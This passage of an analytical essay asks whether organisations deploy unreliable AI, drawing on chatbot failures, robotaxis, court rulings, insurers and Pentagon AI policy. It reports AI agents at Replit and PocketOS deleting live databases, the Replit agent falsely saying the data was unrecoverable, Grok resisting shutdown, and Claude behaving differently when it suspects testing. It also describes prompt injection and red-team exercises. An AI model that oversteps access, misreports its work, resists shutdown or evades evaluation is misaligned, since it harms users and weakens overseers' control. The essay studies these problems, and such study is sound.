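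By 4 February 2026 the city had taken the chatbot down because of both its cost and its quality. According to The Markup, a member of the incoming mayor's transition team had read the press reports and suggested cutting it to save money. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars, while admitting that this would hardly dent a $12 billion budget gap. His predecessor, Adams, had promised the best such system in the world and would have had to admit failure if he withdrew it, whereas Mamdani could blame Adams. The city had known about the faults for nearly two years, so its decision depended more on who was mayor than on any new discovery about the chatbot.

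Coding agents have stayed on the market after more dramatic failures. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out an agent from Replit. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent ran commands anyway and wiped a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. It then told Lemkin, falsely, that the data couldn't be restored. Lemkin asked publicly how anyone could use such a tool for real work.

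Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund, according to SFist (2025). Within 72 hours, the company announced that it would separate customers' development databases from their live ones. It was also working on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Lemkin kept using Replit, and SaaStr later described more than ten working applications that he had built with AI agents like Replit's and that people had used over 750,000 times. In March 2026, investors valued Replit at $9 billion, three times its valuation in the previous funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Replit closes $400M round at $9B valuation* (2026).

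### Products that companies withdrew

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to repair and resell them. It set its offers partly with an algorithm that predicted prices. In November 2021 it closed the business, cut about a quarter of its staff and wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it expected to get back. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices were far less predictable than the company had expected.

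A company that resells thousands of homes at a thin margin can't afford pricing errors of several per cent, even if they look small. Zillow also publishes free estimates of what homes are worth, and at the time it gave their median error as 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for others. Such errors don't cancel out for a buyer, because owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low. The buyer therefore ends up with a disproportionate share of its own overestimates.

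Zillow stopped buying homes but kept publishing its estimates, though the two products used related methods in the same market. As the threshold model predicts, the company withdrew the product whose mistakes it had to pay for. When a published estimate is wrong, the homeowner who relies on it bears the loss.

McDonald's tested an IBM system that took spoken orders at more than 100 American drive-throughs. In 2021 its chief executive said that the system got about 85% of orders right and that staff had to help with roughly one in five. Customers later posted videos of it adding bacon to ice cream or hundreds of dollars' worth of chicken nuggets to an order. In June 2024 the company told restaurants it would end the test. It said it wanted to look at a wider range of voice-ordering systems and still expected to use one eventually, but it did not publicly blame errors. A restaurant doesn't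 save much in wages if an employee must be available to help with a fifth of its orders, so the error rate probably removed most of the financial case for the system.

Apple's summaries condensed iPhone app alerts. In December 2024 one of them, under the BBC's name, falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained. Another summary named the winner of a darts championship before the final had taken place. Apple published no error rate. It first promised clearer labels, then in January 2025 suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps. It brought them back later that year as an option, with a warning that they could be wrong.

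Cruise is the only one of these companies that a regulator stopped. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise, controlled by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department considered the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting their safety by leaving out the dragging. Cruise then halted driverless rides across the country. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition.

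Waymo kept operating in the same city under the same regulators, and by spring 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. But its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, and Waymo recalled its software in December 2025. It kept the service running, even during the hours when the school district had asked it to stop.

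The two robotaxi firms, Cruise and Waymo, are the closest pair here to the two-worlds comparison, because they offered nearly the same service in the same place. Regulators judged Cruise unsafe and withdrew its permission to drive, while Waymo took over more and more of the driving. This fits the view that a system's reliability limits how much people delegate to it. But Cruise had also not been fully open with its regulators, and its owner, General Motors, had less money and patience for robotaxis than Waymo's owner, Alphabet, so safety may not explain the whole difference.

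### What separates the two groups

| Product | Accuracy | Who bore most of the damage | Value to its owner | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | 85%, later 91%, on factual questions | Readers, and firms it misdescribed | High | Expanded, with limits on some topics |
| MyCity chatbot | 85–93%, by the auditors' figures | Businesses that followed its advice | Low | Kept for over two years, then withdrawn |
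| Replit's agent | No figure | The customer | High | Kept, with new safeguards |
| Zillow's home buying | Median error of 2–7% in related estimates | Zillow | Negative | Withdrawn |
| McDonald's ordering | About 85% | Restaurants and customers | Low, still a test | Withdrawn |
| Apple's news summaries | No figure | Readers and news organisations | Low, a free extra | Suspended, then restored |
| Cruise's robotaxis | No comparable figure | The injured pedestrian, then Cruise | Negative so far | Suspended, then closed |
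| Waymo's robotaxis | 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers | Other road users | Losing money, but promising | Expanded |

Accuracy alone doesn't explain which products were kept and which were withdrawn. AI Overviews, the MyCity chatbot and McDonald's ordering system all had accuracy figures of roughly 85–93%, but had three different outcomes. These figures come from different tests, and 85% on hard trivia is a better performance than 85% on hamburger orders.

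The size of the worst loss explains somewhat better which products were withdrawn. Cruise's car seriously injured someone, and Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars. But McDonald's and Apple withdrew products whose worst errors were mostly embarrassing, while Replit's agent stayed on sale after destroying a live database. The visibility of errors doesn't fully explain the pattern either. Drive-through customers notice a wrong order at once, while most people who read a false overview never notice the error, but Replit's agent stayed on sale even though the missing database was obvious to Lemkin.

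The explanation that fits these cases best is the product's value to its owner. Google and Replit had a great deal to lose by withdrawing their products, and Waymo had a business that could become very large. Apple and McDonald's gave up very little by withdrawing theirs. Microsoft's decision to limit Bing's Sydney instead of withdrawing it also fits. The MyCity chatbot is the exception, since it was worth little and still lasted, but a city has no competitors, and the people harmed by the chatbot's mistakes were the business owners it misled.

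Reliability still mattered in these cases, because a product's value partly depends on it. Zillow lost money because its predictions were wrong, and McDonald's saved little because staff had to correct the orders. In both cases a more accurate system might well have survived and taken over more work. When errors cost the owner money, they reduce profit, so a company can honestly say that it closed an unreliable product for financial reasons. The cases therefore support the threshold model more than the insensitivity reading.

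Eight hand-picked products can't establish any of this firmly, because with five possible explanations, at least one was bound to fit. These products also became famous, usually because they failed in an amusing or frightening way. Most withdrawals attract no attention. Three quarters of the firms in the Sinch survey, which ITPro covered, had shut down or rolled back a customer service agent, and hardly any made the news. The grouping also depends on the date. In 2025 the MyCity chatbot would have counted as kept despite its scandal, and Apple's news summaries as withdrawn.

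### Keeping a product but giving it less to do

Many companies changed their product instead of withdrawing it. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) reports that Google stopped showing AI Overviews for questions about the normal range for liver tests after The Guardian found misleading health information in the overviews. They had given simplified ranges without mentioning that these vary with age, sex and ethnicity. According to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026), Google removed them only for particular phrases that had attracted criticism, not for all health searches. Xu and colleagues found that overviews were markedly rarer for politically sensitive searches, which suggests that Google also limits them where an error would cause it trouble.

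Replit kept offering its agent but made it harder for the agent to reach live data. Apple suspended its summaries of news alerts but kept summarizing alerts from other apps. Such changes reduce how much the AI is left to do but barely affect whether it is deployed, so a list of products that stayed on the market after scandals will make companies look less responsive to errors than they are.

Some of these restrictions are very narrow, however. If Google removes overviews only for the two phrases in a newspaper article, it addresses the bad publicity but leaves overviews in place for most similar questions. Safeguards also don't necessarily spread to other companies. In April 2026, nine months after the Replit incident, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The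 outage lasted 30 hours and disrupted PocketOS's customers, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that the company's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The hosting company, Railway, stored the backups in the same place as the data and let a single command erase both without confirmation. The agent's credentials also gave it access far beyond the test system it was meant to fix. A more reliable model would have been less likely to delete the data, but a confirmation step would have prevented the deletion even with an unreliable model. Firms that can easily add such steps have less need to wait for reliable AI.

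### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known legal case about a chatbot's mistake concerned a few hundred dollars. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the family. Its chatbot stated that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel.

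Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted it contained "misleading words" and promised the airline would update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt refused, and the dispute went to British Columbia's online small claims tribunal.

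In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". It also said that Moffatt could have found the right information on the linked page, and that its contract terms ruled out the claim. But it never produced those terms or explained why it shouldn't be liable for information from its own representatives.

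Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the first argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, a failure to take reasonable care over it, reasonable reliance by the customer and a resulting loss. Rivers found all five and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

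Awards of that size are unlikely to change a company's decision by themselves. Suppose an airline saves $4 each time a chatbot replaces a conversation with an employee, and one conversation in 100 misleads a customer as badly as Moffatt's did. If every misled customer won $812, the awards would cost the airline $8.12 per conversation, and it would save money by switching the chatbot off. But few people would keep a screenshot, refuse a coupon and pursue the claim for 15 months. If one misled customer in 50 did so, the awards would cost about 16 cents per conversation, and the airline would keep the chatbot.

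Publicity may have mattered more. Newspapers around the world reported the case, and reporters who visited Air Canada's website after the ruling could no longer find the chatbot. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model.

### Courts and insurers since then

German courts have gone further than the Canadian tribunal. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot had described its two managing doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) explains that the court refused to treat the chatbot as a third party and held the doctors responsible regardless of what data had gone into it. *When AI chatbots lie, companies are liable* (Eckert, 2026) reports that the clinic had already shut the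 chatbot down. The court still ordered the clinic not to repeat the claims, because the clinic had never formally promised not to.

A court in Munich applied similar reasoning to Google later that month. AI Overviews had linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other companies. German law has long treated search engines leniently because they only point to what others have written, and the internet would be unusable without them. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains why the court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews. An overview contains statements that appear on none of the pages it cites, and people can search well without it. The court therefore held Google directly liable, as it would be for its own words.

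Google argued in a German case over its AI Overviews that users could check the sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that the feature would lose much of its benefit if people generally regarded the overviews as unreliable, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). This reasoning makes it harder for companies to advertise an AI's answers while disclaiming them.

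Vetrugno lists two similar rulings from 2025. A Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable for its overviews under competition law, and a Hamburg court applied the law on personality rights to something a chatbot had made up. Neither the Hamm ruling nor the Munich one is final. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google is set to appeal in Munich.

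The Hamm and Munich courts ordered the companies to stop making certain statements, but not to pay damages. German courts can fine a company up to €250,000 for each breach of such an order, which gives it a reason to fix a particular error even if its product is accurate on average. The simplest way for Google to comply may be to show no overviews when people search for the publishers' names, which would again keep the product available but limit its use.

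American law is less settled. As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no decided US case like the German and Canadian ones. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The judge did so partly because OpenAI warns users that its answers may be wrong and the journalist who received this one hadn't believed it. A similar argument about what users ought to know failed in Munich. A 2025 California law, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable.

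DLA Piper thinks the cases may point towards something close to strict liability, in which a company pays for its chatbot's false statements however careful it was. In the threshold model, this would raise the deployer's share of the damage. The effect would depend on the product. A chatbot that quotes fares can do limited harm to each customer, and few customers will sue, whereas a false accusation of fraud can ruin a business and give it a strong reason to sue.

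Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI in general liability policies, starting in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for some of its policies that applies to almost any use of AI. A company whose policy has such an exclusion must pay for its AI's mistakes itself, so it has more reason to choose a reliable system or not to use AI.

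Other insurers sell cover for AI failures. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay when an AI tool performs worse than expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. To price such a policy, someone has to measure the tool's accuracy, which many deployers have never done. But the policy covers only deterioration, so a chatbot that had been right 85% of the time from the start wouldn't qualify for a payment, and the insurer might not object to it.

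### Getting used to the risk

Companies may also tolerate unreliable AI because it hasn't hurt them yet. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" in her study of the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which a space shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven. After earlier flights, engineers had found hot gas eroding the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and the design didn't allow for any such erosion. The shuttle kept coming back safely, and the engineers and their managers came to accept more and more damage as normal. Vaughan argued that they relaxed the standard in small steps, each of which looked reasonable given the one before, and never knowingly gambled with lives.

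Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommends an essay in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies that idea to AI agents. Rehberger is especially concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Companies let agents act on such material, and because nothing bad usually happens, they become less careful or stop having people check. Rehberger thinks they are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security.

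Here, unlike in the threshold model, the company's idea of acceptable risk drifts without anyone deciding to change it. The company can then delegate more to the AI even though the AI is no more reliable than before, which gives some support to the insensitivity reading.

A run of successes can justify more trust in an agent, but it is weak evidence about rare disasters. If an agent has completed *n* tasks without a disaster, the true disaster rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. A company that saves $50 per task and would lose $500,000 in a disaster breaks even at one disaster in 10,000 tasks, so it would need around 30,000 clean tasks to be reasonably sure that the agent was worth using unsupervised. Many teams would relax long before that. Even after 30,000 clean tasks, the company would know little about the risk of prompt injection if nobody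 had attempted it.

Rehberger gives an argument but no measurements, and the usage records don't show whether he is right. Programmers who approve nearly everything an agent asks to do may have become complacent, or they may have learned correctly that most requests are harmless. The PocketOS deletion is at least consistent with complacency. Replit's accident had been widely reported, and its lesson, to keep agents away from live data, was simple, but the same kind of accident still happened at PocketOS the following spring.

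Greater reliability could make this problem worse. Suppose a team gives an agent 20 tasks every working day. If one task in 100 ends in disaster, the team will have a disaster about once a week and will soon restrict the agent or get rid of it. If the rate is one in 10,000, the first disaster will take about two years on average. By then the team may have stopped reading the agent's plans and given it access to far more of their systems, in which case the disaster will do more damage than any of the weekly ones would have.

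## Military orders and contracts

The US Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, is one of the few organisations to have put in writing that it would rather have flawed AI now than better AI later. In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior commanders and officials to assume that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

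### What the January memorandum ordered

Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". The Pentagon's digital and AI office had to report the "deployment velocity" of seven leading projects every month. One project develops AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and another gives three million staff access to commercial models. The office also had to rank a wider set of AI projects by speed and impact, and to get the newest models to users within 30 days of their public release.

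Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with obstacles in data sharing, security approvals, contracting and hiring. A new board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. Decisions to fund or drop AI projects would depend mainly on how much people used the systems and how the systems affected their missions. Usage is much easier to measure than the effect on a mission, so an official who wants to protect a budget has a reason to get people to use a mediocre system.

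Hegseth judged the risk of holding back to be larger than the risk of deploying an unreliable system. Reliability still matters under this reasoning, because a bad enough system could make deployment the larger risk. In the threshold model, he was claiming that the penalty for holding back, *c*, is high.

It is also unclear what he meant by alignment. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security, points out that the strategy doesn't define the word. The digital and AI office's glossary defines it as a measure of how well a model's behaviour represents human preferences or values. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Hegseth mostly criticises AI models for ideological "tuning" and vendors' restrictions on use, so he may not have been thinking of a weapon that attacks the wrong target.

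### Fewer people to run the tests

Hegseth had already cut the independent office that checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 he ordered it to go from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and to end its contractors' support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). He justified the cuts in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) by saying that much of the office's work was redundant and not required by law. But the law still requires the office's approval before a weapon goes into full production, as CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* explains.

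The office had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finishing their tests or being cancelled. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. It warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, but didn't identify a case in which this had happened.

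These cuts covered every kind of weapon and came seven months before the AI strategy, so they weren't a decision about AI. But they make it more likely that the military will field AI weapons without knowing how often they fail. The public will also find it harder to learn about failures, since the testing office has taken its reports off its public website. Officials reportedly feared that adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from the reports. Critics quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) suspect that the department wants less scrutiny.

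In February 2026, the Pentagon's team for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). But the council that coordinates this work stopped meeting in late 2024, before Hegseth took office, so his policies can't be the only reason for the neglect.

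### Orders that ask for reliable AI

Other orders from the same administration do require reliability. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, tells security agencies to adopt AI faster but also to ensure that it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It gives agencies 120 days to draft standard testing methods and makes research on reliability a priority.

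The Pentagon's rules for software, in force since September 2026, treat code written by AI as unverified. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must approve any AI-written change that affects safety or security. Later that month, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delaying anti-drone weapons alongside the risk of using them. Officials are to grant temporary approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Hegseth's policy is close to the threshold model because it counts delay as a risk but still keeps a weapon out of use if its test results are bad enough.

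### Grok's contract

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. Six days earlier, xAI's chatbot Grok had posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a change to the software around the chatbot, not the underlying model.

The contract supports the claim that unreliable AI systems get deployed despite their flaws, because the fault was international news when officials announced the award. It is weaker evidence that officials didn't care about the fault. Contracts like this take months to arrange, the $200 million was a ceiling rather than a payment, and the Pentagon could run the model without the instructions that xAI had given its public chatbot. Officials may also have thought that offensive posts were a poor measure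 of how well a model sorts supply orders.

Other faults were more relevant to military work. CNAS reports that Grok 4, which xAI launched that same month, had a strong tendency to ignore instructions and resist being shut down. In January 2026, while several governments were investigating Grok for producing sexualised images of real people, Hegseth nevertheless said that the department would add it to its networks. His announcement fits the view that unreliable systems get deployed despite their flaws, but it doesn't show how much work the military gives to Grok.

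### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic lost its place at the Pentagon over its restrictions on how the military could use its model, Claude. The military already used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, but Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

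Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objected to mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, but his main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that today's frontier AI is "simply not reliable enough" for them. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and wrote that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer to work together to make the systems more reliable.

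Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The department objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out.

Neither side said it wanted Claude to run fully autonomous weapons at that point. They disagreed about who would decide if the Pentagon changed its mind. Amodei also wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two limits hadn't slowed the military's use of its models. The dispute is therefore not a case of a military deploying a system for a task its maker considered it too unreliable to do. The Pentagon may have wanted to keep that option open, or it may have objected to any supplier having a veto on any subject.

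### The Pentagon's own complaint about reliability

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

In court, the government argued that Claude was unreliable in a different sense. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), its evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. From an operator's point of view, a model that won't carry out lawful orders lacks intent alignment. If its account is true,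 the Pentagon gave up a capable system because it couldn't rely on it to follow orders, which is evidence against the insensitivity reading.

But this may not have been the real reason. In August 2026 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, called the measures "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Lin noted that only days before Hegseth called the company a risk, he had proposed forcing it to supply its technology, and that the government was still discussing the use of Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

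A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one under a different law, which it read as not requiring bad intent by the company. The judges accepted the refusals as evidence even though Anthropic had since resolved them, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

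### What the rivals accepted

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed contracts without the guardrails Anthropic had demanded, and that both faced criticism and resignations as a result. OpenAI, which announced its agreement on 28 February, did publish a limit that bars the Pentagon from using its models to direct autonomous weapons without human control where law, regulation or department policy requires it.

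That limit depends on the strictness of the policy behind it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Trump's June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. If a new version required less human control, OpenAI's limit would weaken too. A statute would be harder to change. Congress has been considering rules on autonomous weapons, but Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes their passage as uncertain.

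When one supplier held back a product partly because it was unreliable, the Pentagon turned to others. This affected who supplied the military's AI, but there is no sign that it reduced the work the military gives to AI. The threshold model leaves out suppliers, who could in principle stop a careless customer from using a system too soon but now have less reason to try. The June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, take this to mean companies that keep limiting government use. Seventeen former national security officials warned the appeals court that its ruling would discourage developers from setting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

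### Whether trust will limit military AI

CNAS shares Hegseth's sense of urgency but expects alignment to matter more as AI improves. It argues that security agencies have held back so far mainly because models weren't capable enough to plan operations or run cyber campaigns. As that changes, adoption will increasingly depend on whether agencies can trust the models.

The paper distinguishes misalignment from ordinary unreliability. If a targeting system makes mistakes because it isn't very good, a more capable version will make fewer, but if it has learned to look for the wrong things, a more capable version may just be better at finding them. A misaligned system may also pass its tests and fail only in conditions they didn't cover, which an enemy will try to create.

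Agencies currently restrict what AI systems can see and do. For example, they keep cyber tools in isolated environments and don't let planning tools carry out the plans. CNAS thinks relaxing these limits would soon bring large advantages if agencies were confident in the systems' alignment. This implies that better alignment will increase delegation, contrary to the insensitivity reading. But CNAS also sees growing pressure to relax the limits simply because the models are more capable, as in Choi's model of firms that give better AI more access. Agencies might then delegate more without good grounds for trust.

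Agencies may struggle to get good evidence that a model is trustworthy, because models tend to behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In some alignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of this suspicion more than 80% of the time, compared with under 10% for its predecessor. CNAS therefore recommends exercises in which a team of people plays a misaligned model, with the same access to email or code, to find out whether the agency's safeguards would stop it. If the safeguards worked, the agency could use a model it didn't fully trust.

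CNAS gives no example of an agency that turned down an AI system because of evidence that it was misaligned. Its best example of distrust hindering adoption is the Anthropic dispute, in which politics played a large part. Its examples of older failures are more informative. In 1991, a software timing error kept a Patriot missile battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003, Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. According to CNAS, accidents like these led to decades of investment in testing. The US military also kept the Patriot, presumably because a flawed missile defence was better than none.

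### What units do with what they are given

An order to adopt AI doesn't guarantee that soldiers will use it. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, identifies eight barriers to military AI in his study for the Carnegie Endowment: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. At least four of these would slow the adoption of even a flawless system. American factories, for instance, can't yet build enough drones. Slow adoption is therefore only partial evidence that unreliability holds the military back.

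Some of Steckler's cases do involve reliability. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Yemen's Houthis, a warship's captain put off installing an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. In Ukraine, fully autonomous drones haven't spread because human pilots still outperform them. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025, even though autonomous technology was becoming easier to get.

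Ukraine makes heavy use of partly autonomous drones that often fail. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%, though their strikes remain imprecise. One company sells a guidance module for $300. If adding it to a $500 drone raised the chance of arrival from 15% to 75%, the cost per arrival would fall from about $3,300 to about $1,070, even though a quarter of the drones would still be lost. A lost drone costs little, so the acceptable error rate is high. Ukraine has cut its approval process for unmanned systems from a year or two to as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that they stop using a system if something goes wrong.

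American forces have also bought flawed systems quickly. The Pentagon's Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 and delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, small exploding drones that had performed poorly against Russian jamming because their early tests hadn't prepared them for it. By contrast, the Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew a year after its 2012 contract but spent six more years in development and testing before the Navy could use it. Despite the long testing, it had a series of accidents in 2020, and the Navy decided to retire it in 2024.

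The Army's Shadow drone shows that official records can greatly overstate how much troops rely on a bad system. From 2014 the Army paired Shadows with Apache helicopters, although the drones took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in weather that the helicopters could. Crews delegated very little to the drones, and some units left them behind when they deployed. The Army still kept the programme going until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. Steckler blames a culture that rewards officers for reporting success.

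Units can also do the reverse and use AI more than the orders suggest, as staff do at cautious civilian employers. Hegseth's plan to judge projects by how much people use them would help reveal both patterns, if commanders report honestly. In October 2026, Hegseth also said that each service would set up its own branch of a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

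Steckler expects most of the barriers to weaken in a total war against an equal opponent, when fielding a weapon too late can be as deadly as fielding it too early. He wants to keep some of them, including testing, in peacetime because he thinks soldiers' trust will decide how widely they use AI. If he is right, cutting the testing office could slow the adoption that Hegseth wants.

### Maven and the Minab school

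The American military has relied on AI most visibly in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Its Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, helps staff process possible targets. Maven has mainly used computer vision, which picks out objects in images, but has recently added language models. An official at the agency that analyses satellite images said that computer vision had raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that the language model Claude raised it to 5,000. These figures measure speed, and Steckler, who reports them, gives none for accuracy.

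The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. Maven reportedly ran Claude when the war began, one day after Trump had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon's order allowed six months to remove them, so this wasn't necessarily disobedience. Still, the military was relying on Claude in combat while its leaders were calling it a security risk.

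One American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. Steckler says it killed more than 175 children and teachers, while Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports about 120 children killed. Press accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Amodei told an interviewer in June that a person makes the final decision on a strike and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one, The Next Web reported. The military opened a formal investigation but had not released its findings by 26 November.

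These explanations have different implications for the claim about unreliable AI, and more than one could be true. If an old database still listed the school as a military site, a more reliable model wouldn't have saved anyone, because it would have passed on the same error. If the software misread an image, its unreliability was the problem. If officers approved the target because the system was usually right, the cause was closer to the automation bias in the experiments.

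The public evidence doesn't establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether Claude processed it, or who reviewed it and how carefully. It also doesn't show that commanders knew of a fault in the system and used it anyway, so the strike doesn't yet support even the claim that this sometimes happens.

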